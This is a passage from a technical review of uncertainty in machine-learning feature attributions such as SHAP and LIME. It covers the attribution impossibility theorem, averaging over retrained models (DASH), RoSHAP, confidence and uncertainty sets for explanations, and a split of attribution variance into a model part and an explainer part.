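Choosing one explanation method does not settle the explanation when several models fit the data equally well. Suppose a lender's data record each applicant's income twice, as $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the outcome to be predicted equals income. Every model of the form

$$f_w(x_1,x_2)=w\,x_1+(1-w)\,x_2$$

then makes the same perfect prediction for every applicant, because $x_1=x_2$ throughout the data. But for an applicant at $(1,1)$, with $(0,0)$ as the background row, the SHAP scores are $(w,1-w)$. A training run that ends at $w=0.7$ gives $(0.7,0.3)$, one that ends at $w=0.2$ gives $(0.2,0.8)$, and one that ends at $w=3$ gives $(3,-2)$.

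These scores contain no sampling error. They differ because SHAP runs the model on the mixed rows $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, where the outputs are $w$ and $1-w$. No applicant has these feature values, so a model's accuracy does not depend on its outputs there. The uncertainty about $w$ is epistemic in the sense that it concerns which model is right, but more data of the same kind would not reduce it, because $x_1=x_2$ in every new row too.

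An explanation of the deployed model should report $(w,1-w)$, because $w affects the output when the two copies differ. For example, if a fault sets $x_1$ to 0 for one applicant while $x_2$ stays at 1, the output of $f_1$ falls from 1 to 0 and the output of $f_0$ does not change. An explanation of what the training procedure tends to produce should average over $w$, which gives $(1/2,1/2)$ if training favours neither copy. If the question is how the outcome depends on income in the world, the data cannot determine how to divide the credit between the copies.

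Lundberg and Lee's original definition of an absent feature removes the variation here. Knowing $x_1$ reveals $x_2$, so if the average prediction is 0, each feature scores 1/2 whatever $w$ is. The drawback is that the scores no longer contain any information about $w$.

Exact copies are rare, but strongly correlated features behave similarly. *The Attribution Impossibility* applies a standard result for linear regression to this case. With $n$ rows, noise variance $\sigma^2$ and two standardised features with correlation $\rho$, the estimated coefficients satisfy

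$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta_1-\hat\beta_2)\ \ge\ \frac{2\sigma^2}{n(1-\rho)}.$$

For 100 rows, $\sigma=1$ and $\rho=0.99$, the standard deviation of the difference between the coefficients is at least 1.41, compared with 0.14 for uncorrelated features. The standard deviation of their sum is only about 0.10. The data therefore determine the features' joint contribution much more precisely than its division between them. Estimating the difference as precisely as with uncorrelated features would take 100 times as many rows.

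### What the impossibility theorem rules out

*The Attribution Impossibility* turns this observation into a theorem about rankings. It ranks features by a global score $\varphi_j(f)$, such as the average absolute SHAP score of feature $j$ in model $f$, and sets three requirements:

- A ranking is faithful to a model $f$ if it puts $j$ above $k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f)>\varphi_k(f)$.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
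- It is complete if it puts one feature of every pair above the other. (This is unrelated to the rule that SHAP scores add up to the prediction minus the base value.)

The theorem assumes that, for any two features in the same correlated group, the first scores higher in some model in the class and the second scores higher in another. The paper calls this the Rashomon property. If a class of models has this property, no feature ranking can be faithful to every model, stable and complete at once.

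To prove this, suppose $f$ scores $j$ above $k$ and $f'$ scores $k$ above $j$, as in the pair $f_{0.7}$ and $f_{0.3}$ from the income example. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, say $j$. If the ranking is also stable, it puts $j$ first for $f'$ too, but a ranking faithful to $f'$ puts $k$ first. The paper includes a version of the proof checked in Lean, a proof-checking language.

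The theorem follows almost directly from its assumption, since a constant ranking trivially cannot agree with models that conflict, as noted in an appendix to the paper. Showing when equally good models conflict is harder, and the paper does so with a symmetry argument. Suppose that swapping $j$ and $k$ leaves the distribution of the data unchanged and that, for every model in the class, the version with these two inputs swapped is also in the class. Then any model that scores $j$ above $k$ has a counterpart with the same expected loss and the opposite order. For example, swapping the inputs of $f_w$ gives $f_{1-w}$.

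If training is random and treats the two features alike, each order should also occur half the time. This step requires exact ties to have probability zero, which the paper argues only informally. The conclusion does not apply to a training procedure that is deterministic or has a built-in preference for one of the features.

The swapping argument does not require correlation, since it also applies to two independent features with equal effects. Correlation matters because it lets the order of the features change between models even when their effects differ. The paper simulated an outcome that depends on two features whose coefficients average 1, and measured how often their order differed between retrained models.

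| Correlation | Equal coefficients | Difference 0.1 | Difference 0.3 | Difference 0.5 | Difference 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 52% | 44% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 50% | 48% | 44% | 27% |

The pattern fits the regression formula, but the exact thresholds are doubtful. At a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2, this simulation gave a flip rate of 48%, but a second simulation in the same paper gave 0%.

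The paper also extends the theorem to scores that take correlations into account, as Lundberg and Lee's original definition does. The extension requires features with equal causal effects and symmetric positions in the causal structure, and it still needs at least one model that scores them unequally. No such model exists when the features are exact copies, because every $f_w$ scores them equally. The paper's experiment does not test the extension directly, because its software only approximates these scores with background data.

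### How often retraining changes the order

The main experiment used 50 gradient-boosted tree models, trained with different seeds on the Wisconsin breast cancer data, which have 569 patients and 30 features (435 pairs of features). Each model's features were ranked by average absolute TreeSHAP score, and a pair was called unstable if its flip rate exceeded 10%. When all 50 models shared the same training and test sets, 102 pairs (23%) were unstable. The number rose to 162 (37%) when each seed also had its own train-test split.

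Two measurements of tumour size, worst perimeter and worst area, have a correlation of 0.98 and changed order of importance in 48% of comparisons. Mean area and mean concave points have a correlation of 0.82 but changed order in only 2%, because one is clearly more important. A set of real loans from Lending Club had three correlated pairs of features and no unstable pairs. Screening by correlation alone would therefore flag many stable pairs as unstable.

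Instability also depends on whether training has a random element. Without random sampling of rows or features, the software produced 50 identical rankings on the same data. When each model was instead trained on a different 80% of the rows, 45 pairs became unstable.

The paper infers from the two main counts that randomness in the models accounts for about 63% of the instability ($102/162$) and variation in the test sets for the rest. This inference fails for several reasons. One is that the paper counts pairs with flip rates above 10%, and the ratio of such counts can differ greatly from the model's share of the variance. Suppose the difference between two features' scores is normally distributed, with variance 1 from the model and another 1 from the test set, so that the model's share is 50%. If the average difference is 1.5 for every pair, the flip rate is 7% with a fixed test set and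 14% with varying ones. No pairs exceed 10% with the fixed test set and all of them do with varying ones, so the ratio of counts is 0. If the average difference is 1, the flip rates are 16% and 24%, so all pairs exceed 10% either way and the ratio is 1.

Converting a ratio of unstable pairs into a share of variance depends on how the average differences are distributed. If they are spread evenly around the threshold and every pair has the same variances, the number of unstable pairs is proportional to the standard deviation. A ratio of 0.63 then means a variance share of $0.63^2$, or about 40%.

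Each seed's own split changed its training data as well as its test set, so the 60 extra pairs reflect both changes. The two counts may also use different measures. The highest flip rate with the fixed test set was 0.51, which is possible for the share of model pairs that disagree but not for the share of models in the minority. With varying splits the highest rate was 0.500, which the share of disagreeing pairs cannot equal with 50 models. Exceeding 10% takes three dissenting models when counting disagreeing pairs and six when counting the minority. Using the same measure for both counts would lower the ratio or leave it unchanged.

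In a survey of 77 public datasets, the paper found at least one unstable correlated pair in 52 (68%). It calls this estimate conservative because 20 models per dataset would miss many borderline pairs. But using so few models also produces false positives. The paper calculates that a pair whose true minority share is 5% has a 7.5% chance of counting as unstable. With 20 such pairs, if they are independent, there is a 79% chance that at least one counts as unstable. False positives may partly explain why the share of datasets with an unstable pair rises from 35% among those with fewer than 20 features to 93% among those with 20 or more.

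Individual explanations can also vary. One simulated lender had five correlated income features. For 43% of its 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason for refusal depended on which of 25 retrained models the lender used.

### Averaging over retrained models

The paper's remedy, DASH, trains $M$ models with different seeds and averages their scores:

$$\bar\varphi_j=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\varphi_j(f_i).$$

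If the models are independent, the variance of the average is the variance for one model divided by $M$. Let $\Delta$ be the average difference between two features' scores and $\sigma$ its standard deviation across models. For the average to show the wrong order at most 5% of the time, the number of models must be at least

$$M=2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where 2.71 is the square of 1.645, the usual normal multiple for a one-sided 5% error.

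On simulated data with a feature correlation of 0.9, averaging 25 models cut the flip rate from 18.7% to 3.7%. Repeating the SHAP calculation on resampled data for a single model did not reduce the rate, which was 18.8%, because the noise comes from training.

For worst perimeter and worst area, $\Delta/\sigma$ is about 0.15, which requires about 120 models. The paper reports flip rates of 45% for one model, 30% for averages of 25 models and 0% for averages of 50. The 0% rate is not very informative, because the averages came from a pool of only 50 models, so every average of 50 contains the same models.

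Averaging also shifts the explanation from the deployed model to the training procedure. If the deployed model is $f_1$, an average of $(1/2,1/2)$ gives half the credit to a feature that the model does not use. The paper acknowledges that the ranking is reproducible for a fixed model and that it becomes unstable when the model is retrained. This weakens its claim that a single-model audit for discrimination is a coin flip, because two auditors who examine the deployed model with an exact explainer will agree, even though two who retrain it may not.

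A lender that can run all $M$ models could close this gap by deploying their average. Shapley values are additive, so if the models share the same background data, the averaged signed scores for an applicant are exactly the SHAP scores of the averaged prediction. This does not hold for DASH's global scores, because DASH takes absolute values before averaging.

### Reporting ties

If two features are truly interchangeable, $\Delta$ is 0 and no number of models settles their order, just as no number of background rows settled it for the tied features of $x_1x_2$. The paper proves that averaging produces an exact tie only for a balanced ensemble, in which each feature leads in equally many models. With randomly trained models, someone has to declare the tie. The paper's test uses

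$$Z=\frac{|\bar\varphi_j-\bar\varphi_k|}{\hat\sigma/\sqrt M},$$

where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the difference across the $M$ models, and treats the pair as tied if $Z$ is below 1.96.

Reporting ties leaves the ranking incomplete. A refused applicant, for example, learns that income and debt-to-income ratio were jointly the main reasons but not which mattered more. A tie means only that these $M$ models were not enough to determine the order, so training more may break it.

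A pair of features can pass the test and still have a high flip rate. The paper's formula for the flip rate is $\Phi(-Z/\sqrt M)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and $M$ is the number of models. With 25 models and $Z=1.96$, this gives 35%, although the paper puts the rate at no more than about 2.5% for pairs with $Z$ above 1.96. In this case, the order of the average scores is probably right, but about a third of retrained models would reverse it.

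For tied features, the paper recommends reporting the total for the group. In the income example, the total is 1 for every $w$, so it describes the deployed model and remains stable when the model is retrained. The signed scores have to be added before any absolute values are taken. At $w=3$, the scores $3$ and $-2$ sum to 1, but their absolute values sum to 5.

### RoSHAP

Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, include stability in the ranking itself. They draw a bootstrap sample (rows chosen at random with replacement), refit the model on it and compute SHAP scores for the rows left out. The absolute scores of feature $j$ over those rows add up to $U_j$. After many repetitions, the feature's score is

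$$\mathrm{RoSHAP}_j=(1-P_{0j})\,\frac{m_j^2}{s_j},$$

where $P_{0j}$ is the share of runs in which $U_j$ is zero, $m_j$ is the median of the nonzero values and $s_j$ is the standard deviation of $U_j$. A feature with a median of 10 and a standard deviation of 5 scores 20, while one with a median of 8 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 32. The steadier feature ranks first although its typical contribution is smaller. A RoSHAP score is therefore no longer a share of any prediction.

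When a strong predictor is recorded twice, the formula can rank both copies below much weaker features. Suppose each refitted model uses only one of the two income columns, and each column has $U_j=10$ in half the runs and 0 in the rest. Then $P_{0j}=0.5$, $m_j=10$ and $s_j=5$, so each column scores 10. A single income column with a median of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 would score 100.

The main simulation by Xiang and colleagues does not test this, because its features are correlated only through the outcome. It has 600 observations and 1,000 features, ten of which carry a signal. With 1,000 bootstrap runs, RoSHAP placed eight of the ten in its top 12 and the lowest at 85th. With ten runs, the top 12 again contained eight, but the lowest fell to 317th. A single SHAP run ranked four of the signals first to fourth and another twelfth, but gave the strongest signal a score of zero. The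 comparison omits a plain average of the bootstrap scores, so RoSHAP's gain could come from refitting the model many times and not from its formula.

Xiang and colleagues also argue that $U_j$ is approximately normal, so a few runs would be enough to estimate its distribution. To prove this, they assume that a feature's scores for different rows are independent. But all the scores in a run come from the same refitted model, so they are all zero if that model omits the feature. In the duplicated-income case, $U_j$ has two peaks. The approximation also failed on a leukaemia dataset with 72 samples and 7,129 gene measurements, where a few observations dominated the variance.

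### Uncertainty sets for the best model's explanation

Retraining shows how much a procedure's results vary, but the retrained models can all share the same error. *But Are You Sure?* (Marx, Park and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes auditing a model from scientific inquiry, where the explanation is meant to reveal something about the process that generated the data. For inquiry, the target is $\phi(f^*)$, the explanation of the model $f^*$ with the lowest expected loss in the class. If the class contains the true distribution of outcomes given the features, and expected loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones, $f^*$ is that distribution. Otherwise, it is only the best approximation in the class.

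Nobody knows $f^*$, so Marx and colleagues construct a set $C$ that contains its explanation with high probability:

$$P\big(\phi(f^*)\in C\big)\ge 1-\alpha .$$

Their frequentist construction needs a bound $\varepsilon_n$ such that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the average loss on the $n$ training rows, $L_n(f)$, is within $\varepsilon_n$ of the expected loss $L(f)$ for every model in the class at once. Then, for any model $f$,

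$$L_n(f^*)\le L(f^*)+\varepsilon_n\le L(f)+\varepsilon_n\le L_n(f)+2\varepsilon_n .$$

The middle step holds because $f^*$ has the lowest expected loss. Its training loss is therefore within $2\varepsilon_n$ of the lowest training loss. Explaining every model that meets this condition gives $C$. In the income example, every $f_w$ has the same loss, so the interval for $x_1$ covers every value of $w$ that the class allows.

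For a single score, the ends of the interval are the smallest and largest scores among the collected models. Marx and colleagues search for these extremes by training models on different weighted combinations of the loss and the score. If the search misses them, the interval is too narrow, so the guarantee holds only if the optimisation is exact.

The Bayesian construction puts a prior on the models, draws $T$ models from the posterior, explains each one and takes quantiles of the scores. The score of one further draw is equally likely to take any rank among the others. With 39 draws, it lies between the smallest and largest scores with probability $38/40$, or 95%. This guarantee is conditional on the observed data and requires that the prior is right and that the draws come from the exact posterior.

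Where the data provide no information, the interval reflects only the prior. Suppose each coefficient in the income example has an independent standard normal prior. As rows accumulate, the sum of the coefficients approaches 1, but their difference keeps its prior variance of 2. The 95% interval for the score of $x_1$ therefore settles at −0.89 to 1.89, and more data will not narrow it further.

Exact posterior draws are impractical for neural networks, so Marx and colleagues add a version that needs only the prior. It adapts conformal prediction, which uses past errors to calibrate prediction intervals. The program draws a model from the prior, uses it to generate outcomes for the real inputs, fits a new model to those outcomes and measures the distance between the two models' explanations. After 100 repetitions, the 96th smallest distance becomes the radius of a 95% set around the explanation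 of the model fitted to the real data. The 95% coverage is guaranteed on average over the prior, but not for each dataset.

One experiment tested the methods on simulated data with three features, the first two of which had a correlation of 0.99. It used 100 randomly drawn sets of true coefficients, with 100 rows of data for each, and a coverage target of 95%. The baseline for comparison was the spread of explanations from 100 linear models fitted to resampled data.

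| Method | Prior | Coverage (%) | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of refitted models | none | 50.7 | 0.25 |
| Frequentist | none | 100.0 | 3.93 |
| Bayesian | correct | 95.0 | 0.97 |
| Bayesian | wrong mean | 75.1 | 0.86 |
| Bayesian | wrong variance | 96.0 | 0.87 |
| Conformal | correct | 96.0 | 1.05 |
| Conformal | wrong mean | 98.7 | 1.06 |
| Conformal | wrong variance | 98.0 | 1.06 |

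The range of results from the refitted models excluded the true value about half the time. The refits used ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients and so tends to divide credit evenly among correlated features. When only the first feature mattered, the refitted models consistently underestimated it. DASH and RoSHAP have the same weakness if a reader takes their results as statements about the world, because retrained models can agree and still share an error.

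The frequentist interval always contained the true value but was about four times as wide as the others, because its bound has to hold for every distribution. The conformal version remained reliable with both wrong priors in this test, but it isn't guaranteed to do so with others.

Nobody can check coverage on real data, because the true explanation is unknown. Marx and colleagues applied the conformal version to neural networks on eight tabular datasets. They identified displacement, horsepower and weight as important for a car's fuel economy but could draw no firm conclusions about a protein dataset. These intervals depend on a normal prior for the network's weights, which is hard to justify. The results also have no causal interpretation, even if the set contains the explanation of the true distribution.

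### Confidence intervals for population SHAP

Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, define a target that does not depend on a trained model. They use the regression function $\mu_0(x)=\mathbb E[Y\mid X=x]$, the true average outcome for people with features $x$, and let $\phi_a(x)$ be the SHAP score of feature $a$ for that function, with the whole population as background. They construct confidence intervals for the feature's average absolute score, $\mathbb E|\phi_a(X)|$, and its average squared score, $\mathbb E[\phi_a(X)^2]$.

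The obvious estimate replaces $\mu_0$ with a fitted model and averages the results, but any error in the model carries over into the estimate. Suppose the true score is 1 for half the population and −1 for the other half, and the fitted model shrinks every score by 10%. The estimated average squared score is then 0.81 instead of 1, and averaging over more people does not correct the error.

Whitehouse and colleagues add two corrections. For two independent people with data $(X,Y)$ and $(X',Y')$, they compute

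$$|\phi(X)|^p+\gamma(X)\big\{\psi(X,X';\mu)-\phi(X)\big\}+\alpha(X')\big\{Y'-\mu(X')\big\},$$

with $p=2$ for squared scores, and average this over all pairs in the sample. Here $\phi$ and $\mu$ are estimates of the SHAP scores and the regression function, and $\psi$ is the SHAP score of $X$ with $X'$ as the only background row. The term with $\gamma$ corrects errors in $\phi$. The term with $\alpha$ uses the prediction errors on real outcomes to correct $\mu$.

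In the example, with $\mu$ known exactly, $\gamma$ is twice the estimated score. The correction adds $2\times0.9\times0.1=0.18$ on average and brings the estimate to 0.99, leaving an error of $0.1^2$, the square of the original error. Because errors now enter only as squares or products, flexible machine-learning models can be accurate enough, and the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is a valid 95% interval in large samples. For absolute scores, which have a kink at zero, the method replaces $|u|$ with the smooth function $|u|\tanh(\beta|u|)$ and lets $\beta$ grow with the sample size at a controlled rate.

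The usual normal approximation fails for a feature with no influence, because its score is zero for everyone and the estimated standard error also shrinks to zero. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest setting a minimum for the estimated variance, which keeps the interval valid but can make it wider than necessary.

The method also requires that mixtures of two people's features could occur in the population, and not too rarely. Formally, the ratio of the density of independently mixed features to the density of features as they occur together must have a finite moment of order slightly above 2. For two jointly normal features, this condition holds only if their correlation is below 0.5 in absolute value, although Whitehouse and colleagues call it mild. The test by Marx and colleagues, which used a correlation of 0.99, would violate it. If the two features are exact copies, no one has $x_1=1$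 and $x_2=0$, so the average outcome for such a person is undefined and there is no population SHAP score to estimate.

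## Attributions from many sampled models, split into a model part and an explainer part

One response to having many plausible models is to explain each of them and keep the whole collection of attributions. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe this collection as an explanation distribution. Let $q$ be a probability distribution over trained models, and let $\tau_x(\theta)$ be the attribution that an explainer returns for model $\theta$ at input $x$. The explanation distribution $Q_x$ gives a set $A$ of attributions the probability

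$$Q_x(A)=q\big(\{\theta:\tau_x(\theta)\in A\}\big),$$

which is the chance of drawing a model whose attribution lies in $A$. In the duplicated-income example, if $q$ makes $w$ uniform between 0 and 1, the score of $x_1$ is uniform between 0 and 1 as well. For an explainer that samples, such as LIME, each draw consists of a model $\theta$ and an independent seed $\xi$, and the attribution is $\tau_x(\theta,\xi)$.

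The idea came from work on Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights instead of a single set of values. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) applied layer-wise relevance propagation to networks sampled from this distribution and mapped percentiles of each pixel's score. If a pixel's score is positive at the 5th percentile, it is positive in 95% of the explanations. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) defined the distribution of explanations for any deterministic explainer. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022), a study of ocean dynamics, treated scores as more trustworthy if they had the same sign in every sampled network.

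*Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks* (Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro, 2024) combined four ways of sampling networks with several explainers. On images, Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, varied less than Integrated Gradients. But low variance can also mean that a method barely responds to the model, as the wine-quality example suggested for LIME. Chiaburu and colleagues cite tests in which some saliency methods gave similar maps for trained networks and networks with random weights.

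### Three ways to draw a model

In Bayesian statistics, $q$ should be the posterior over the weights given the training data. Sampling exactly from this posterior is impractical for neural networks, so Chen and colleagues use three substitutes.

The Laplace approximation is a normal distribution centred on the trained weights. It is narrow in directions where a small change in the weights would raise the training loss steeply and wide where the loss is flat. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random neurons during prediction as well as training, so each pass uses a slightly different network. A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained separately from different seeds. It has no explicit posterior, and Chen and colleagues treat its members as draws from whatever distribution random training produces.

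### Deriving the split

Let $R$ be the score of one feature, and let $m(\theta)=\mathbb E_\xi[\tau_x(\theta,\xi)]$ be its average over the explainer's seeds for a given model. The deviation of $R$ from its overall mean has two pieces:

$$R-\mathbb E R=\big(R-m(\theta)\big)+\big(m(\theta)-\mathbb E R\big).$$

Squaring this and averaging gives the two squared terms and a cross term. For any given model, the first bracket averages to zero and the second is constant, so the cross term vanishes. What remains is

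$$\mathrm{Var}(R)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(m(\theta)\big)}_{\text{model part}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{Var}(R\mid\theta)\big]}_{\text{explainer part}}.$$

This split is the law of total variance with the trained model as the conditioning variable. The model part is the model variance, and the explainer part is the explainer variance averaged over models. The two parts add up to the total variance, and both are finite whenever it is.

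Suppose the sampled models have the form $f=a\,x_1x_2$, where $a$ has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. The explainer again draws $K$ background rows, each equally likely to be (0,1) or (1,0). For a given model, the score of $x_1$ at $(1,1)$ has mean $a/2$ and variance $a^2/(4K)$. The model part is $0.01/4=0.0025$. The explainer part is $1.01/(4K)$, which is also about 0.0025 at $K=100$. With 10,000 background rows, the explainer part falls to about 0.000025, while the model part does not change.

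The split also avoids the double counting in Hwang and colleagues' design, where one experiment measured $\sigma_a^2+\sigma_c^2$ and the other measured $\sigma_b^2+\sigma_c^2$. Here the model part is $\sigma_a^2$ and the explainer part is $\sigma_b^2+\sigma_c^2$, so the interaction between model and background, $\sigma_c^2$, counts only once.

### Several runs per model

Two of the three explainers in Chen and colleagues' experiments are deterministic, so all the variance in their attributions comes from the models. The third, LIME, is random, and they ran it once on each sampled model. They acknowledge that this measures the total variance but cannot separate the model part from the explainer part. For example, if LIME gives scores of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.20 on three models, the variance is 0.01, but it could come entirely from differences between the models or entirely from noise in LIME.

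A second run on each model, with a new seed, makes the parts distinguishable. Suppose the results are as follows.

| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Average | Variance within the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.0008 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.0008 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.0008 |

With $M$ models and $r$ runs on each, the estimates are

$$\hat V_{\text{explainer}}=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}s_i^2,\qquad \hat V_{\text{model}}=s_{\text{avg}}^2-\frac{\hat V_{\text{explainer}}}{r},$$

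where $s_i^2$ is the sample variance of the runs on model $i$ and $s_{\text{avg}}^2$ is the sample variance of the $M$ averages. The subtraction is necessary because an average of $r$ runs still contains $1/r$ of the explainer's variance. In the example, the explainer part is 0.0008 and the averages have a variance of 0.0100. The model part is therefore $0.0100-0.0004=0.0096$, or 92% of the total of 0.0104.

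Three models are too few to trust that percentage. If the scores are normally distributed and LIME is equally noisy on every model, the 95% confidence interval for the model's share runs from about 22% to nearly 100%. Extra computation is best used here mainly to sample more models, since two runs on each already measure a small explainer part well enough. When the explainer part dominates, the subtraction can give a negative estimate of the model part, which analysts usually report as zero.

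Every run also needs its own seed. In the table, the second run is always 0.04 higher than the first. If all the first runs had shared one seed and all the second runs another, this gap would come from the seeds and shift every model equally. The model part would then be the full 0.0100, and subtracting half the explainer part would be a mistake.

An exact explainer avoids the problem. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) uses SHAP for logistic regression, which always produces the same explanation for a given model, so all the variation in its SHAP scores comes from the models. The paper also uses LIME, but subtracting SHAP's variance from LIME's would not isolate LIME's noise, because the SHAP scores explain the log-odds and the LIME scores explain the probability.

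### When explainer noise hides the model part

The variance of attributions across models also has a use in explaining why a prediction is uncertain. Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, proved that if each model's scores sum to its output, the entries of their covariance matrix sum to the variance of the output. For two features,

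$$\mathrm{Var}(f)=\mathrm{Var}(\phi_1)+\mathrm{Var}(\phi_2)+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_1,\phi_2).$$

The covariance can cancel the variances. In the duplicated-income example, the scores are $w$ and $1-w$, so the covariance is minus the variance of $w$ and the output does not vary.

*No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* uses the individual variances to identify the features that make a prediction uncertain, but notes that this interpretation fails for explainers that use sampling. Its wine-quality experiment ranked 11 features by the variance of their scores across networks sampled with dropout, then repeated the calculation with new seeds. The rank correlation between repetitions was at least 0.96 for the gradient methods and relevance propagation, but only 0.13 for LIME and 0.005 for sampled Shapley values.

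The sampled Shapley values had almost the same variance for every feature. The entropy of the variances was 2.38, close to the maximum of 2.40 for 11 equal values. Sampling noise would produce this pattern if it were similar in size for every score and much larger than the differences between models. Subtracting an estimate of the explainer part, as in the three-model example, could reveal which features have scores that differ between models.

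### The error bound

The split describes whatever distribution $q$ supplies, which may be far from the posterior. Chen and colleagues therefore bound the distance to the explanation distribution of the exact posterior, $P_x$. Let $\gamma$ be a one-number summary that never changes by more than the attribution does, such as the score of a single feature. Write $\bar\gamma_S$ for its average over $S$ independent draws from $Q_x$, and $\gamma^*$ for its expected value under $P_x$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error of the average satisfies

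$$|\bar\gamma_S-\gamma^*|\;\le\; W_1(Q_x,P_x)+D\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2S}}.$$

$D$ is the largest possible distance between two attributions. The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn $Q_x$ into $P_x$. Moving probability by some distance changes the expected value of $\gamma$ by at most that distance, which gives the first term. The second term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of bounded quantities strays from its expectation.

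Only the second term shrinks with more draws, and it shrinks slowly. For a single score between 0 and 1 and $\delta=0.05$, it is 0.61 with five draws, 0.30 with 20 and 0.14 with 100. A version that covers all 640 time points of a waveform at once gives 1.01 for a five-member ensemble, which exceeds the whole range of the scores and so excludes no possible values.

The first term can't be calculated in practice because that would require the exact posterior. Chen and colleagues show that it stays small if the approximate weights are close to the exact ones and the explainer changes smoothly between them. Their bound adds a penalty for pairs of models between which the explainer does not change smoothly, for example because a ReLU is on in one and off in the other. The bound applies to averages but not to variances, so it can't be used to judge how accurately the model and explainer parts have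 been estimated.

### The power-disturbance experiments

Chen and colleagues tested the approach on recordings of mains voltage with 15 types of disturbance, such as sags (temporary drops) and swells (temporary rises). The recordings were synthetic, so the researchers knew exactly where each disturbance was. They trained small convolutional networks to identify the type of disturbance and explained their predictions for 7,500 test waveforms. The ensemble had five networks, and the Laplace approximation and dropout supplied 20 samples each.

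Two measures compare an explanation with the true location of the disturbance. Overlap compares the time points in the disturbance with an equal number of top-scoring points, dividing the number in both sets by the number in at least one of them. Relevance mass is the share of the total absolute score that falls inside the disturbance. Eight of the 15 disturbance types fill almost the whole waveform, so nearly every method reaches an overlap of about 0.997 on them. The table gives averages over the other seven types for explanations computed by occlusion, which hides part of the signal with a sliding window.

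| Models explained | Overlap | Relevance mass |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.257 | 0.173 |
| Deep ensemble, average | 0.299 | 0.147 |
| Laplace, average | 0.257 | 0.165 |
| Dropout, average | 0.252 | 0.184 |

The ensemble improved overlap by 0.042, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.035 to 0.049 across five test sets. The interval does not include variation between ensembles, because the explanations for every test set came from the same five networks. Overlap rose from 0.618 to 0.773 for swells and from 0.291 to 0.364 for sags, but fell from 0.654 to 0.601 for oscillatory transients. Relevance mass fell on average. With the ensemble fixed, the choice of explainer made a larger difference. LIME had a relevance mass of 0.409 and an overlap of only 0.225.

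Part of the ensemble's gain may come from explaining a different classifier. A signed occlusion score is a difference between two predicted probabilities, so averaging it over five networks gives the occlusion score of their averaged prediction. The ensemble was also slightly more accurate than the single network (98.1% compared with 97.7%). Both measures test whether an explanation finds the disturbance, so a faithful explanation would get a low score if the network recognised sags from the recovery afterwards.

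In a companion study, *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation*, Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026) used a larger network and noise-free recordings, and the ranking reversed. Over all 15 types, averaging an ensemble's explanations lowered overlap from 0.718 to 0.699, whereas in the first study it had raised overlap from 0.651 to 0.671. The Laplace approximation did best, with a relevance mass of 0.691 at the 5th percentile of the scores, against 0.671 for one network. They attribute the reversal to the network and to their use of percentiles, but percentiles cannot explain why the ensemble's plain average also scored below the single network.

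Neither ranking shows whether the spread of the explanations has the right size. Chen and colleagues checked how often a band built from some draws contained further draws. In theory, a fifth score should fall between the smallest and largest of four others with probability 3/5, and they observed 60.1%. For dropout, the 90% band contained 82.1% of new draws, exactly the reference value for bands built from 20 draws. But this test compares a method only with itself, so doubling the spread of the draws would double the width of the bands and leave the coverage unchanged.

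### First-order propagation

Chiaburu and colleagues estimate the variance from derivatives, without sampling. For a small change $\Delta$ in the input, an explanation $e$ changes approximately linearly:

$$e(x+\Delta)\approx e(x)+J_x\Delta,\qquad J_x=\frac{\partial e}{\partial x}.$$

If $\Delta$ has covariance $\Sigma$, the covariance of the explanation is approximately $J_x\Sigma J_x^{\top}$, which reduces to the formula $\sigma^2J_xJ_x^{\top}$ from the introduction when the noise is independent. The same approximation applies to noise in the weights $\omega$, with $J_\omega=\partial e/\partial\omega$ in place of $J_x$. For a linear model with scores $\beta_ix_i$, noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in the coefficients gives each score a variance of exactly $x_i^2\sigma^2$.

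To compare explainers, they condense the covariance matrix $\Sigma_e$ of the $m$ scores into one number, the mean uncertainty in the explanation:

$$\mathrm{MUE}=\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_e)}{m\,\lVert e(x)\rVert^2}.$$

The trace $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_e)$ is the sum of the scores' variances. For the gradient of $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, both variances are $\sigma^2$ and the squared length of the explanation is 2, so the MUE is $\sigma^2/2$.

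This number cannot be compared between datasets with different numbers of features. Suppose each of $m$ features has a score of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The variances sum to $0.01m$ and the squared length is $m$, so the MUE is $0.01/m$. That is 0.0011 for nine features and 0.000013 for the 784 pixels of a digit image, although the scores are equally uncertain in both cases.

Chiaburu and colleagues compared the approximation with simulations on a digit classifier (MNIST) and a network that predicts cars' fuel economy from nine features (Auto MPG). They added normally distributed noise with standard deviations from $10^{-6}$ to 0.5, averaged the results over ten inputs from each dataset, and found three patterns.

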